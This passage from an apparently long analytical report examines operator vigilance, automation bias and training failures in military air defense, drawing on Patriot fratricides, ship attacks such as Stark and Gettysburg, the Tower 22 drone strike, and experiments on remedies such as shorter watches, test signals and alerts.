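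Hawley made the prediction 11 years before the event, which supports his explanation. It also calls for some caution, because he began the inquiry with a theory of what had gone wrong. He then wrote or co-wrote all the project's main reports, so they should not count as separate confirmations. The Army's own board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, provide better support. Both also criticized how the Army trained its crews. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them with confusing scenarios and surprises.

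### An automatic mode from another system

Hawley's team called the first cause "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, hitting the wrong object was a minor concern. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where objects are harder to tell apart. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode, and Hawley's early studies had supported that advice for conventional air threats. He thought the software too "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement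 once it had begun.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came too fast for operators to manage each step, so crews used the automatic mode against them. Some crews reported near-fratricides, but the Army came to be impressed with the system. According to Hawley, the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less.

Later tests repeatedly showed that the software could misclassify tracks. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and operator training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could. Units learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Patriot crews were instructed not to doubt the automation, which goes further than the complacency found in experiments, where people usually knew that the automation could fail but neglected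 to check it.

### Drills and inexperienced crews

The board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for its "rote drills". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco explain in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006) that the Army taught air battles much as it taught crews to set up their equipment. An instructor can mark each step in setting up a launcher because the sequence is fixed. An air battle has no fixed sequence, and a trainee could meet the standard for every separate task without understanding what was happening in the sky.

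Unit exercises were often what the researchers called free play, in which a crew worked through a scenario without close supervision or much explanation of its mistakes. Hawley and colleagues recommended deliberate practice instead, in which an expert coach watches the trainee, explains why each decision was good or bad, and has the trainee repeat the parts that went wrong. The automation made the real equipment harder to learn on, because it did most of the work a beginner needed to practice.

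The researchers also compared how many months Israeli and American officers took to qualify as tactical control officers.

| Job | Courses | Learning on the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot officer | About 4 months | As little as 4 months | About 8 months |
| U.S. Patriot enlisted operator | Nearly 5 months | As little as 4 months | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | 15 months | At least 16 months | At least 31 months |
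| U.S. en route air traffic controller | 4 months | 24 to 36 months | 28 to 40 months |

Even these totals overstate how much enlisted soldiers trained to operate the system, since more than half of their course dealt with maintenance. The Israeli total includes officer training and a period as an enlisted operator, so part of the gap comes from a different career path. But Israeli officers benefit from having already done the enlisted operator's job in the shelter.

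Hawley and colleagues based the American figures on expert estimates and did not compare the error rates of American and Israeli crews. The table therefore shows that American crews had much less preparation, but not how many mistakes more training would have prevented. They cited research suggesting that becoming even a beginning expert in a complex job takes about 5,000 hours of practice. Eight months of full-time work comes to roughly 1,400 hours, and American crews did not spend all of that at a console.

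The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the positions that controlled engagements, in the battery's shelter and at battalion headquarters. A 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database describes the crew that shot down the Tornado as inexperienced. Still, the researchers avoided putting too much blame on the crews, who had followed their training and done what their commanders encouraged.

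### What "vigilance" meant

Neither Hawley's 2007 report nor his 2017 account describes any comparison of performance early and late in a watch. Neither states how long the crews had been at their consoles before the two fratricides. The 2007 report treats "vigilance problems" as monitoring failures caused by automation bias, which does not depend on a long watch. The project therefore did not measure a vigilance decrement, although its name might suggest that it did.

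The incidents do not look much like the failures at Mackworth's clock, because the crews noticed the events on their displays. The crew that engaged the Tornado noticed the symbol, queried the transponder and responded to what they took for an attack. In the second incident, the tactical director noticed the track and gave an order about it. Neither crew detected the system's mistake, and there is no evidence that they would have detected it earlier in the watch.

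Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or did not remember it in the heat of the moment. A rest break would not have prevented the error if he didn't know. If he forgot, fatigue might have contributed, but so might the pressure of an apparent missile attack.

Fatigue may also have contributed in the case of the Tornado, which crossed the battery's radar in the middle of the night, early in the war. The performance of NORAD's operators declined especially on the midnight shift. But fatigue has not been established as a cause in the Tornado case, and sleepiness is not in itself a vigilance decrement.

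Vane's description of the job combines two different demands. Taken literally, it means the operator spends 1,439 minutes of the day waiting and one minute fighting. Research on the vigilance decrement, with its laboratory work on rare, brief signals, concerns the waiting. It is much less relevant to the fratricides, which happened during the fighting, after something on the display had already caught the crew's attention.

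The quiet hours could still affect the engagement by weakening the operator's situation awareness, which is the understanding of what is in the sky, what it means and what it is likely to do next. Hawley interprets Vane's "one minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to recover that understanding. An operator who had been following the traffic into Ali Al Salem might have doubted that a track on the same route was a missile, but one whose attention had drifted for half an hour could hardly reconstruct the traffic in ten seconds.

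A vigilance decrement could plausibly contribute to a fratricide in this way, but poor training could leave the same gap. An operator who had never learned to use the pattern of friendly traffic would miss the contradiction even when fully alert. Researchers could separate the two causes by testing both novices and experts early and late in a watch. The Patriot project did not attempt such a test, which probably would not have served Vane's purpose, since he already had evidence that the training needed to change.

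In 2017, Hawley used Vane's email to illustrate how hard it is to stay alert when nothing happens. Laboratory research supports that claim, but his explanation of the fratricides depends mainly on trust, training and the design of the automatic mode. The documents and tests his team reviewed support those causes much more strongly.

### Changes to the system

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control over Patriot units, first withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defense. Crews then needed specific permission for each engagement, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for them to get it. Patriot units did not fire again during the war, but Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles. The absence of further fratricides is therefore weak evidence that the restriction was a good solution. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

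The Army later replaced the standby procedure with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track. The launchers no longer have to go into standby, so the order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 should not have the same effect. But like semi-automatic mode, Weapon Safe offers little protection if the crew trusts every label.

The researchers thought that Patriot's problems had more to do with how people and units worked together than with individual pieces of equipment, so the Army tried moving the decision to fire to a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post, similar to the combat information center on a Navy cruiser. A larger team with more information might catch an error that two people in a shelter would miss. It might also take longer, which would matter when there are only seconds to decide.

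The Army tested the idea in 2006, along with new software meant to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, report that crews completed their training events before the test without meeting the performance objectives. During the test, Hawley saw frequent fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly matched tracks. The organizers often rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses.

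The test showed that new software had not solved the problem. Nobody could tell from it whether the Fire Coordination Center was a good idea, because the effects of the design could not be separated from those of inadequate preparation. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the existing standard provided. According to Hawley, those who requested the software's release mostly ignored these problems.

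### Changes to training

Training improved in some respects. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach operators how to query the system about a classification. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

However, a crew trained on the old incidents can learn to recognize the false missile of 2003 and still accept a different mistake. Hawley and colleagues had warned in 2006 that an abnormal event becomes routine once crews have practiced it often enough. Trainers would need to keep changing the failures so that crews learn to look for contradictions in general.

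The researchers and the air defense school also demonstrated deliberate practice, using soldiers from an operational unit and expert instructors, and Hawley reported positive results. Units later gained access to the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the method of instruction, which his team considered more important. The Army also kept moving people between jobs before they could become expert at Patriot. In 2011 Hawley quoted J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who had found in the latest Patriot test that the system still required more expertise than the Army's training standard supplied.

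By 2017 Hawley had still seen no substantial increase in the length of training. Incidents like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He thought automation was necessary against a large missile attack, and he wanted crews to learn through experience when to trust it. But he had also come to doubt that training could fully solve the problem, and he called reliable supervision of such a complex system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

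Patriot's more recent use in Ukraine and the Gulf does not settle whether operators become less vigilant during a watch. The number of missiles shot down measures the performance of the whole system and leaves out the wrong labels that operators caught or accepted. Crews under repeated attack also keep a different kind of watch from crews who wait months for a single launch. Showing a decrement would require records of how long each operator had been at the console when a threat or a wrong label appeared, including the cases that ended well.

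## Investigations of missed threats and mistaken engagements at sea and on bases

A vigilance decrement is a more natural explanation for a missed attack than for a mistaken engagement during a battle. The Patriot crews of 2003 fired at tracks they had noticed, but other crews have failed to fire, or even to sound an alarm, when their equipment could have revealed an attack, sometimes after hours when little happened.

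### Sheffield: a warning from another ship

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine aircraft hit the British destroyer Sheffield with an Exocet, a missile that flies just above the waves. The attack killed 20 of the crew and injured 26. According to UK Defence Journal, the Royal Navy's board of inquiry thought quick and correct reactions might have foiled the attack.

Sandboxx, a military news site, reports that some of the crew were "bored and a little frustrated" by the lack of activity. The anti-air warfare officer was having coffee in the wardroom, and his deputy had gone to the toilet. The captain, a submariner, and the executive officer, a helicopter pilot, were also away from the operations room. A transmission to another vessel had blanked out equipment that might have detected the aircraft.

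A nearby British ship, Glasgow, did detect the threat. Sheffield's officer of the watch failed to react, and the anti-air warfare officer, who had been urgently recalled, did not believe the ship was within the missile's range. The board attributed the watch officer's inaction partly to inexperience but more to "inadequacy".

Detection may have declined during the watch, but that would explain little, because Glasgow had already detected the threat and the errors were in judging Glasgow's report. The anti-air warfare officer's belief about the Exocet's range matters more than how long he had been on duty. Boredom may have made it easier for two officers to leave their posts at the same time, which fits Kurzban's idea that people withdraw from dull work. But their absence would have left those posts uncovered at any point in the watch.

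### Stark: an aircraft that everyone knew about

Investigators reconstructed the attack on the American frigate Stark almost minute by minute. On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the ship was patrolling the Persian Gulf when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at it, killing 37 sailors.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, whose report the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out. He found that the officer responsible for the weapons and the tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defense from the combat information center, had both been on watch for more than an hour.

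Stark's crew had plenty of warning about the Mirage. An American radar aircraft reported it at about 8 p.m., and the destroyer Coontz relayed its position every three to five minutes. At 8:15 Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer to watch it closely. At 8:55 he asked why Stark's radar was not showing it. An operator switched the radar to its 80-mile mode, and the Mirage appeared 70 miles away. The table shows what followed.

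| Time | Range in nautical miles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9:03 p.m. | 43 | An operator asks to radio a warning, and the tactical action officer tells him to wait |
| 9:05 | 32.5 | The aircraft turns toward the ship, and nobody in the center notices |
| 9:07 | 22.5 | The aircraft fires its first missile; the tactical action officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 9:08 | About 12 | The aircraft fires its second missile; the ship radios its first warnings |
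| 9:09 | About 10 | A weapons radar locks on to the aircraft, and the first missile hits |

An operator tracked the aircraft continuously from 9:01 until the impact, but the crew did not notice its turn for one or two minutes. This lapse is the part of the attack that most resembles a missed signal in a laboratory, because something changed on a display after more than an hour of watching and nobody reported it. A vigilance decrement may have contributed. But the tactical action officer had already put off a radio warning two minutes before the turn, during a conversation about the aircraft. His team expected it to fly past and was preparing to collect data for a routine report.

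The crew had reasons for this expectation. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraq had flown 330 such missions in the previous nine months, and Iraqi aircraft passed over American warships daily but had not attacked any. They had hit 40 other ships, however, and the officer who briefed Stark on the rules of engagement had said that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. Even if all 330 missions had come near an American warship, the absence of attacks would be consistent with a risk of nearly 1 percent each time.

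Coontz's crew had much the same experience as Stark's. Three days before the attack on Stark, a Mirage came within 39 miles of Coontz. The crew radioed for identification, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff launchers, which release metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Mirage never turned toward them, and none of these steps would have hurt a pilot who meant no harm. Coontz's crew was quick to take precautions but not to fire, while Stark's tactical action officer wanted strong evidence even before making a radio call.

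False alerts made the crew's position worse. The operator of the console that detects enemy radar had switched off its audible missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. Without the sound, he would notice a missile warning only if he looked at the right part of the screen at the right moment. Neither he nor a second operator saw one.

The ship was also poorly prepared to use its weapons. The automatic tracker for the search radar was out of order. One weapons operator had gone to the toilet at about 8:50 and not come back. When an officer went to take over another weapons console at 9:07, he had to ask the executive officer to get out of the chair. The Phalanx, a gun that can track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, was in standby throughout, so the crew wasn't supervising an automatic defense that night.

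In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel said the ship's radars and electronics had not worked as advertised. Sharp's investigation concluded that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership". A faulty sensor might explain why nobody saw the missiles on a screen, but not why the crew did so little about an aircraft they had been tracking for eight minutes. Expectation and poor readiness explain most of that inaction, and a decline in attention could account for at most the minute or two after the turn.

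### Tower 22: the end of a night shift

Tower 22 is a small American base in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. At 5:35 a.m. on 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The Washington Post (2025) obtained a redacted copy of the Army's investigation.

The crew in the operations center worked 12-hour night shifts. The Post does not report when the shift began. If it began at 8 p.m., the crew had been on duty for more than nine hours when the drone struck, and if it began at 6 p.m., for more than eleven. The investigators listed "cumulative exhaustion" among the causes.

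Just after 4 a.m., the base received a report that local militias had discussed a drone attack on social media, and the second-in-command told the crew to "stay vigilant". At 5:30 the crew watched an American surveillance drone come in to land. A minute later, while they were still following it with a powerful camera, the screen pinged and showed an unknown object approaching from the south. Nobody told the base to take cover in the four minutes before the explosion.

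Members of the crew later said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens. They remembered two objects, which they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter. If one of these was the drone, they had detected it but misjudged it; otherwise, they had missed it. The radar was little help because it could not classify an object as a drone.

This is the strongest of the cases for a decline during the watch. The crew was probably many hours into a night shift, and a person who has become less willing to report a doubtful object might well call it a bird. But the landing drone could have distracted a fresh crew just as easily, and the attackers may have timed their strike to coincide with the landing. Describing the exhaustion as "cumulative" also suggests that some of the crew were tired before the shift began. A vigilance decrement is possible, but the evidence does not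 distinguish it from sleep loss or distraction.

The order to stay vigilant had little chance of helping. A similar appeal had failed with Mackworth's observers, even though they knew what to do when they saw a signal. At Tower 22, roles were unclear and the battle drills were inadequate. An enlisted leader, rather than an officer, ran the night shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

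Commanders above the base had also rejected requests for a better radar and for a system to shoot down drones. Better detection might still have saved lives, because four minutes was enough time to send at least some people to the bunkers. Afterward the Army cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders and added training. Because it made these changes together, no one could tell from any later improvement which of them had worked.

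In an early New York Times article, *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*, two officials said that the defenders had mistaken the hostile drone for the returning American one. An early article in The Washington Post suggested instead that it had flown too low for the base to detect. Mistaking the drone for a friendly one would call for better identification, while failing to detect it would call for better radar. Neither account matches the later finding that an unknown object appeared and nobody assessed it.

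Early reports can even be wrong about who fired. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. The first reports attributed the losses to ground air defenses, but later reports of preliminary findings attributed them to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If a pilot shot down the F-15Es, the incident is not evidence about people at air defense consoles.

### Vincennes and Gettysburg: aircraft taken for attackers

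On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier. The crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter, and some of them reported that it was descending although it was climbing.

The crew found the aircraft quickly, in the middle of a battle, and then reported a threat that did not exist. Failing detection explains this error poorly, and observers in vigilance experiments usually become less willing to report a threat as time passes. The attack on Stark, less than 14 months earlier in the same waters, had also given American crews reason to fear waiting too long.

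The cruiser Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea shortly before 2 a.m. local time on December 22, 2024. It fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

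Gettysburg's crew had good reason to expect an attack. Yemen's Houthi forces had tried to attack U.S. Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. That night the Houthis had responded to an American strike with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, sooner than the crew expected. The ship's displays showed the two Super Hornets as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

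Several other sources of information had failed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes trouble with Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, and with the identification friend or foe system. The people on watch did not know that the identification system was not working. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

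Not knowing about the identification fault was especially dangerous because such a fault can make a missing reply useless as evidence. Suppose that a friendly aircraft's reply appears on the screen 95 percent of the time when the system works, and that a cruise missile never replies. A missing reply is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, so an officer who initially saw a 20 percent chance that a contact was a missile should raise it to about 83 percent. If the system is broken and no replies appear, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. Even a perfectly alert officer who believed the equipment was working could therefore become far too confident that a contact was a missile.

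Gettysburg's crew also thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that the systems were working, combined with distractions on watch. The captain, who decided to fire, had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. In its summary, the U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training, weak cohesion in the carrier's group and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

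The error also continued after the first warning. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

Fatigue may have played a part. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* says that crews in the carrier's group often worked on limited sleep between long shifts. That describes the whole deployment, though, and neither Air Force Times nor The War Zone says how long the watch team had been at its consoles that night. The crew might have lost track of the returning aircraft because their attention had declined, but they also had bad information and were under attack. They did notice the contacts, which contradicts a decline in detecting threats, but they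 may have become worse at following friendly traffic.

Stark's crew expected another harmless flight because they had already seen hundreds, while Gettysburg's crew expected a missile because of a long series of attacks and a raid that same night. Expectation can explain both the missed threat and the mistaken engagement, whereas a growing reluctance to report threats could explain only the missed threat.

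### The watches that nobody investigates

Stark's tactical action officer had been on watch for more than an hour, well past the half-hour mark at which the performance of Mackworth's observers had begun to decline. This timing is weak evidence of a decrement, because most of any watch comes after its first half-hour. If crews were equally likely to fail at every moment, seven in eight failures during a four-hour watch would still happen after the first half-hour, as would 23 in 24 during a 12-hour shift.

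To show that detection declined during a watch, investigators would need to know how many threats or wrong labels crews faced at each stage, and how many they caught. Coastal Command's scientists came close by analysing contacts by time on watch. An accident investigation starts with one failure. If crews on other ships had overlooked a turning Mirage every week, nobody would have investigated unless the pilot attacked. Coontz's careful response is on record partly because Stark's crew later responded so differently.

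Investigators also know which contact mattered. At Tower 22, they could single out one ping at 5:31 a.m., but the crew had to judge it among birds, distant objects and a friendly drone. Knowing how many unknown objects the radar showed on an ordinary night would help establish how unusual that ping was. If there were dozens, the crew might have failed to assess one more because months of pings had been harmless, rather than because of the early hour.

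The investigators' purpose also affects what they find. They usually have to decide who was responsible, and witnesses know it. The inquiry into Stark recommended courts-martial for Brindel and his tactical action officer, though the Navy reprimanded them instead. An officer who may be court-martialed has good reason to emphasize faulty equipment, and a navy has reason to emphasize leadership because it can replace a captain. Neither has much reason to test whether detection falls after an hour on watch.

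Official secrecy also limits the available evidence. The Army withheld more than half of its 4,500-page report on Tower 22 and redacted much of the rest. The Navy withheld many of the conclusions from the public version of its Gettysburg investigation.

These investigations are better at ruling explanations out. An operator on the Stark was tracking the aircraft, so a failure to detect it cannot explain why the crew did not act. Gettysburg's crew fired at two aircraft that posed no threat, so it could not have been overlooking every possible threat. A case can also show that a particular failure is possible, such as a crew switching off an alarm that sounds too often. Finding out how often crews do this, and whether they do it more as a watch goes on, would require data from watches that ended without an accident.

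## Trials of remedies

Commanders have to set watch lengths and train crews without knowing how often operators miss things on uneventful nights. Controlled trials can help because researchers can change one thing at a time, whereas the Army changed several things at once after the attack on Tower 22. But a remedy that helps people monitor a stream of digits for half an hour may do little for a crew that sees one threat a year. It also has to be practical in a small shelter with very few qualified people.

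### Shorter watches and a second watcher

In practice, Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time in a theater of war, according to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, a study by Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) for the Army Research Institute. Those hours are probably a period of duty, not unbroken time at the screen. Three people staff a battery's shelter. The tactical control officer and an assistant supervise the engagement software, and the third person runs communications.

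A battery on 12-hour shifts needs four people to fill its two supervising positions around the clock. A half-hour limit, with operators alternating, would raise that to eight. Each position would change hands 48 times a day. Coastal Command's radar operators took about a quarter of an hour to reach their best, so settling in could use up half of every turn. Without extra people, one operator would have to do both jobs while the other rested. The soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed already regarded doing both jobs as inevitable, and it can overload even a knowledgeable operator.

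One military experiment supports a limit of about an hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes how soldiers stood in a foxhole position for three hours, watching a realistic scene for pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. They pressed a key when they saw one, then fired a rifle simulator. Over the three hours, they became slower to detect targets, and their mood shifted from vigor to fatigue. The researchers, Johnson and McMenemy, advised limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. Measuring how much of this decline a one-hour limit would prevent requires a comparison with soldiers working one-hour turns.

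Operators also need to sleep during their time away from the console. In a simulated radar task, detections fell from 100 to 70 percent as people's time awake rose from 6 to 66 hours, a loss three times as large as Teichner's average vigilance decrement. In another experiment, people returned to their normal level after just four hours of sleep if they had been awake for 40 hours, and after eight hours if they had been awake for 64. But people who slept their usual eight hours several hours earlier or later than normal also detected signals less well. Shorter watches could therefore help less if the rota keeps changing when operators sleep.

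The extra people could watch together instead of taking turns. If two operators each detect 70 percent of signals and their misses are unrelated, together they detect 91 percent. That figure is optimistic for an air defense crew, because two operators with the same training who trust the same label will tend to make the same mistake. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites five experiments in which teams outperformed individuals, one in which they had no advantage and one in which they did worse. In another experiment, a companion improved a person's performance only if the companion could see how well that person was doing. This favors making the second operator responsible for checking the first.

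### Rest or a change of task

Half an hour of rest restored performance on Mackworth's clock test, and Helton and Russell found that rest helped more than a change of task. Later work is more favorable to a change of task. In *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016) compared continuous watching with watching interrupted by either a rest or a different, demanding task, and both interruptions reduced the decline.

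*Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025) repeated the comparison with 45 students. For about 30 minutes, students pressed a key for every digit except 3, which made up about one digit in seven. Halfway through, one group watched a three-minute film of landscapes, another did a word-and-color test, and the third continued without a break. Accuracy fell significantly only in the third group. Relative to that group, the word-and-color test improved the odds of a correct response by about 34 percent and the film by about 28 percent. Only the first difference was statistically significant, but with 13 to 17 people in each group, the trial was too small to show whether one kind of break worked better than the other.

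With either break, students' minds still wandered more as the session went on. The breaks preserved accuracy mainly when students said they were concentrating. Such breaks would therefore not reduce a console operator's lapses in attention, which are the failures most likely to make the operator miss an obvious threat.

A short break causes little disruption if the second operator can cover both positions for three minutes. How the resting operator spends it may not matter much. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* describes a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments in which pictures of nature had no significant advantage over the control conditions.

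*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports an experiment on filling the time between watches with other work. People worked three consecutive 12-hour days, doing four one-hour vigilance tasks a day with data entry in between. They grew more drowsy and strained over each day and across the three days, especially when the data entry was heavy and the vigilance task relied on memory.

### Feedback and test signals

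Feedback reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's clock test, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports considerable evidence that feedback or cues during training improve later performance. An observer who learns about a miss can relax a criterion for reporting signals that has become too strict. But on a quiet live watch, almost all feedback would confirm that nothing was there, and Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback makes people even more reluctant to report rare targets. For feedback to be useful, some signals must appear, and on most watches they would have to be artificial.

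Airport security already tests screeners with artificial threats. Threat image projection adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns of the test after responding to the picture or missing it. In air defense, such tests could change both what operators expect and how readily they fire. If one track in 1,000 is a threat, an observer with a d′ of 3 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad does best with a criterion that detects 21 percent of threats. Adding about 19 test threats per 1,000 tracks would make one track in 50 a threat, real or simulated. The best criterion would then detect 58 percent of threats, but false alarms would rise about 36-fold, to 0.26 percent of harmless tracks.

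A console that inserted only simulated attackers would make its crew more likely to fire on friendly aircraft. A better mix would include friendly aircraft labeled hostile, so that the crew would sometimes be right to question the computer.

At ten tracks an hour, 19 tests per 1,000 tracks is about one test every five hours. That might keep operators from assuming that threats never come, but it would hardly prevent lapses, since Mackworth's observers were shown a signal every few minutes and still detected fewer as the watch went on.

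A short practice session with frequent signals before the watch might be safer. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who began with frequent signals later did better than people who began with rare ones, regardless of how common the later signals were. This leaves open whether ten minutes of practice would still help late in a long shift.

A false track on a weapon's console is far more dangerous than a false image of a gun on a baggage screener's display, as the F/A-18 shootdown showed. To prevent a repeat, test tracks would have to exist only on the operator's display. The software that assigns weapons should never receive them, or automatic mode could fire before the operator had looked. A separate safeguard should block any launch against a test track, even if the operator orders one. The tracks would also have to stay off the data links, because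 a neighboring unit might mistake one for an attacker. If a track loses the marker that identifies it as a test, it should disappear from the screen, and all testing should stop when a real attack seems likely.

Even with these safeguards, an operator who has learned that some tracks are tests may hesitate over a real threat, or press the button too freely because a test can do no harm. Asking operators only to report a suspicious track, and ending the test before any decision to fire, would reduce both risks.

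Patriot crews fight simulated air battles in training. In *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, Hawley (1994) planned a personal computer simulator that would include built-in training and score operators' performance. Simulation lets crews practice handling rare events without risk to aircraft. But a crew that knows it is in an exercise expects an attack, so the exercise can't show whether an operator would notice one in the ninth hour of an ordinary night.

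### Alerts and cues

An alert lets the operator respond to a warning instead of having to watch the right part of the screen at the right moment. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026) reports a test of two warnings in a driving simulator, where people in a semi-autonomous car took part in a virtual meeting until they had to take over the driving. They responded significantly faster to an emergency-style warning than to a less urgent one that presented the takeover as planned.

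Drivers who hear one warning in a session have good reason to believe it, but an air defense crew would hear many false ones. An alarm might catch 99 percent of threats and go off for 1 percent of harmless tracks. At a console that shows 87,600 tracks a year, one of them a threat, the crew would hear about 876 false alarms a year, more than two a day, and at most one real one. Engineers could make the alarm stricter, so that it goes off for 0.1 percent of harmless tracks. With the same sensitivity, it would then catch about 94 percent of threats, and the crew would still hear about 88 false alarms a year.

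Operators learn from this record, as the crew of the Stark did before one of them switched off the missile alarm. According to Drzymala and colleagues, Patriot operators may also turn off or ignore alerts when they don't understand which mode the system is in.

Operators who trust an alarm may overlook a threat that it misses, because its silence seems to confirm that all is well, as apparently happened with Skitka's students. An alert therefore works best when added to a display that operators have other reasons to keep checking.

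Changing how signals are presented can also help. People detect more signals when matching sights and sounds arrive together than when they get either alone, and researchers have demonstrated this benefit with submarine sonar operators. In another experiment, making all the sounds louder halfway through a session improved detection for the rest of it. This would be easy to try on a sonar headset but harder to copy on a radar display.

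Cues that give the likely time or direction of an attack reduce uncertainty but also narrow the search. A crew told to watch the north may take longer to notice a drone from the south.

### Handing tasks back to the operator

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested adaptive automation in 1996 by making people temporarily do a task the computer normally did. Participants flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. Some had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes during the second session. After the automation resumed, this group detected more of its failures than participants who had never taken over.

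A brief return to manual work is one of the few remedies proposed for supervisors of automation that researchers have tested on detection of the automation's mistakes. The benefit lasted beyond the ten minutes of manual work. Participants may have regained the habit of checking the engines, or simply been reminded that engines can fail. Either would help a crew that had come to trust every label. But the experiment lasted 90 minutes and failures occurred throughout, so the effect might fade over a night without any.

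Hawley had proposed a similar scheme for air defense two years earlier, in which operators could give tasks to the computer when they were busy and take them back later. He noted that operators would have the extra work of setting up the aid and switching it on and off. His proposal was an agenda for research and did not test detection. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, later measured the effect of such switching in three experiments with 40 people each. Workload stayed higher for a time after a task passed between manual and automatic control.

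The timing of a handover therefore matters. In a 1975 experiment, people who moved abruptly from a slow event rate to a fast one detected considerably fewer signals than people who had worked at the fast rate throughout. A console that returned tasks to the crew as a raid began would add to their work just as the event rate jumped. It could also leave the crew unsure who was in control, as the tactical director seems to have been before the F/A-18 shootdown.

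A safer version would return identification to the operator during quiet hours and leave the firing controls unchanged. The console could hide its labels for a few routine aircraft, have the operator classify them by height, speed and route, and then show both answers. Operators would get almost immediate feedback while practicing the skill they need to catch a wrong label. This arrangement would need its own trial.

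### Training for Patriot crews

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, and had them rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission. Incomplete understanding of the system averaged 6.9 out of 8, and automation bias only 3.0. Most soldiers thought the Army's emphasis on the consequences of a wrong decision to fire had stopped them from simply accepting the system's advice. Warrant officers with specialist knowledge of Patriot were more worried about automation bias. Their caution seems wise, since the students in Skitka's study often followed wrong advice from an aid they underrated.

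Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training but did not test their effect on detection. Some are for individual operators, such as teaching them why the system behaves as it does and what its actions lead to. Others are for crews, such as practice in sharing work and learning one another's roles before deployment. Standard measures of supervisory skill would let trainers give feedback on more than whether a missile hit its target.

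None of the proposals is an exercise in keeping watch, even though the study lists vigilance as a key skill. Soldiers seldom monitor the system for long periods until they deploy, so the skill is hard to train at home. Cobb, Brent and colleagues likewise warned in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (2014) that peacetime practice often falls short of wartime demands. Experienced soldiers in the interviews recognized that vigilance can decline over long periods at the console, and that operators then rely more on the automation. These soldiers were well placed to notice the decline, but nobody measured it.

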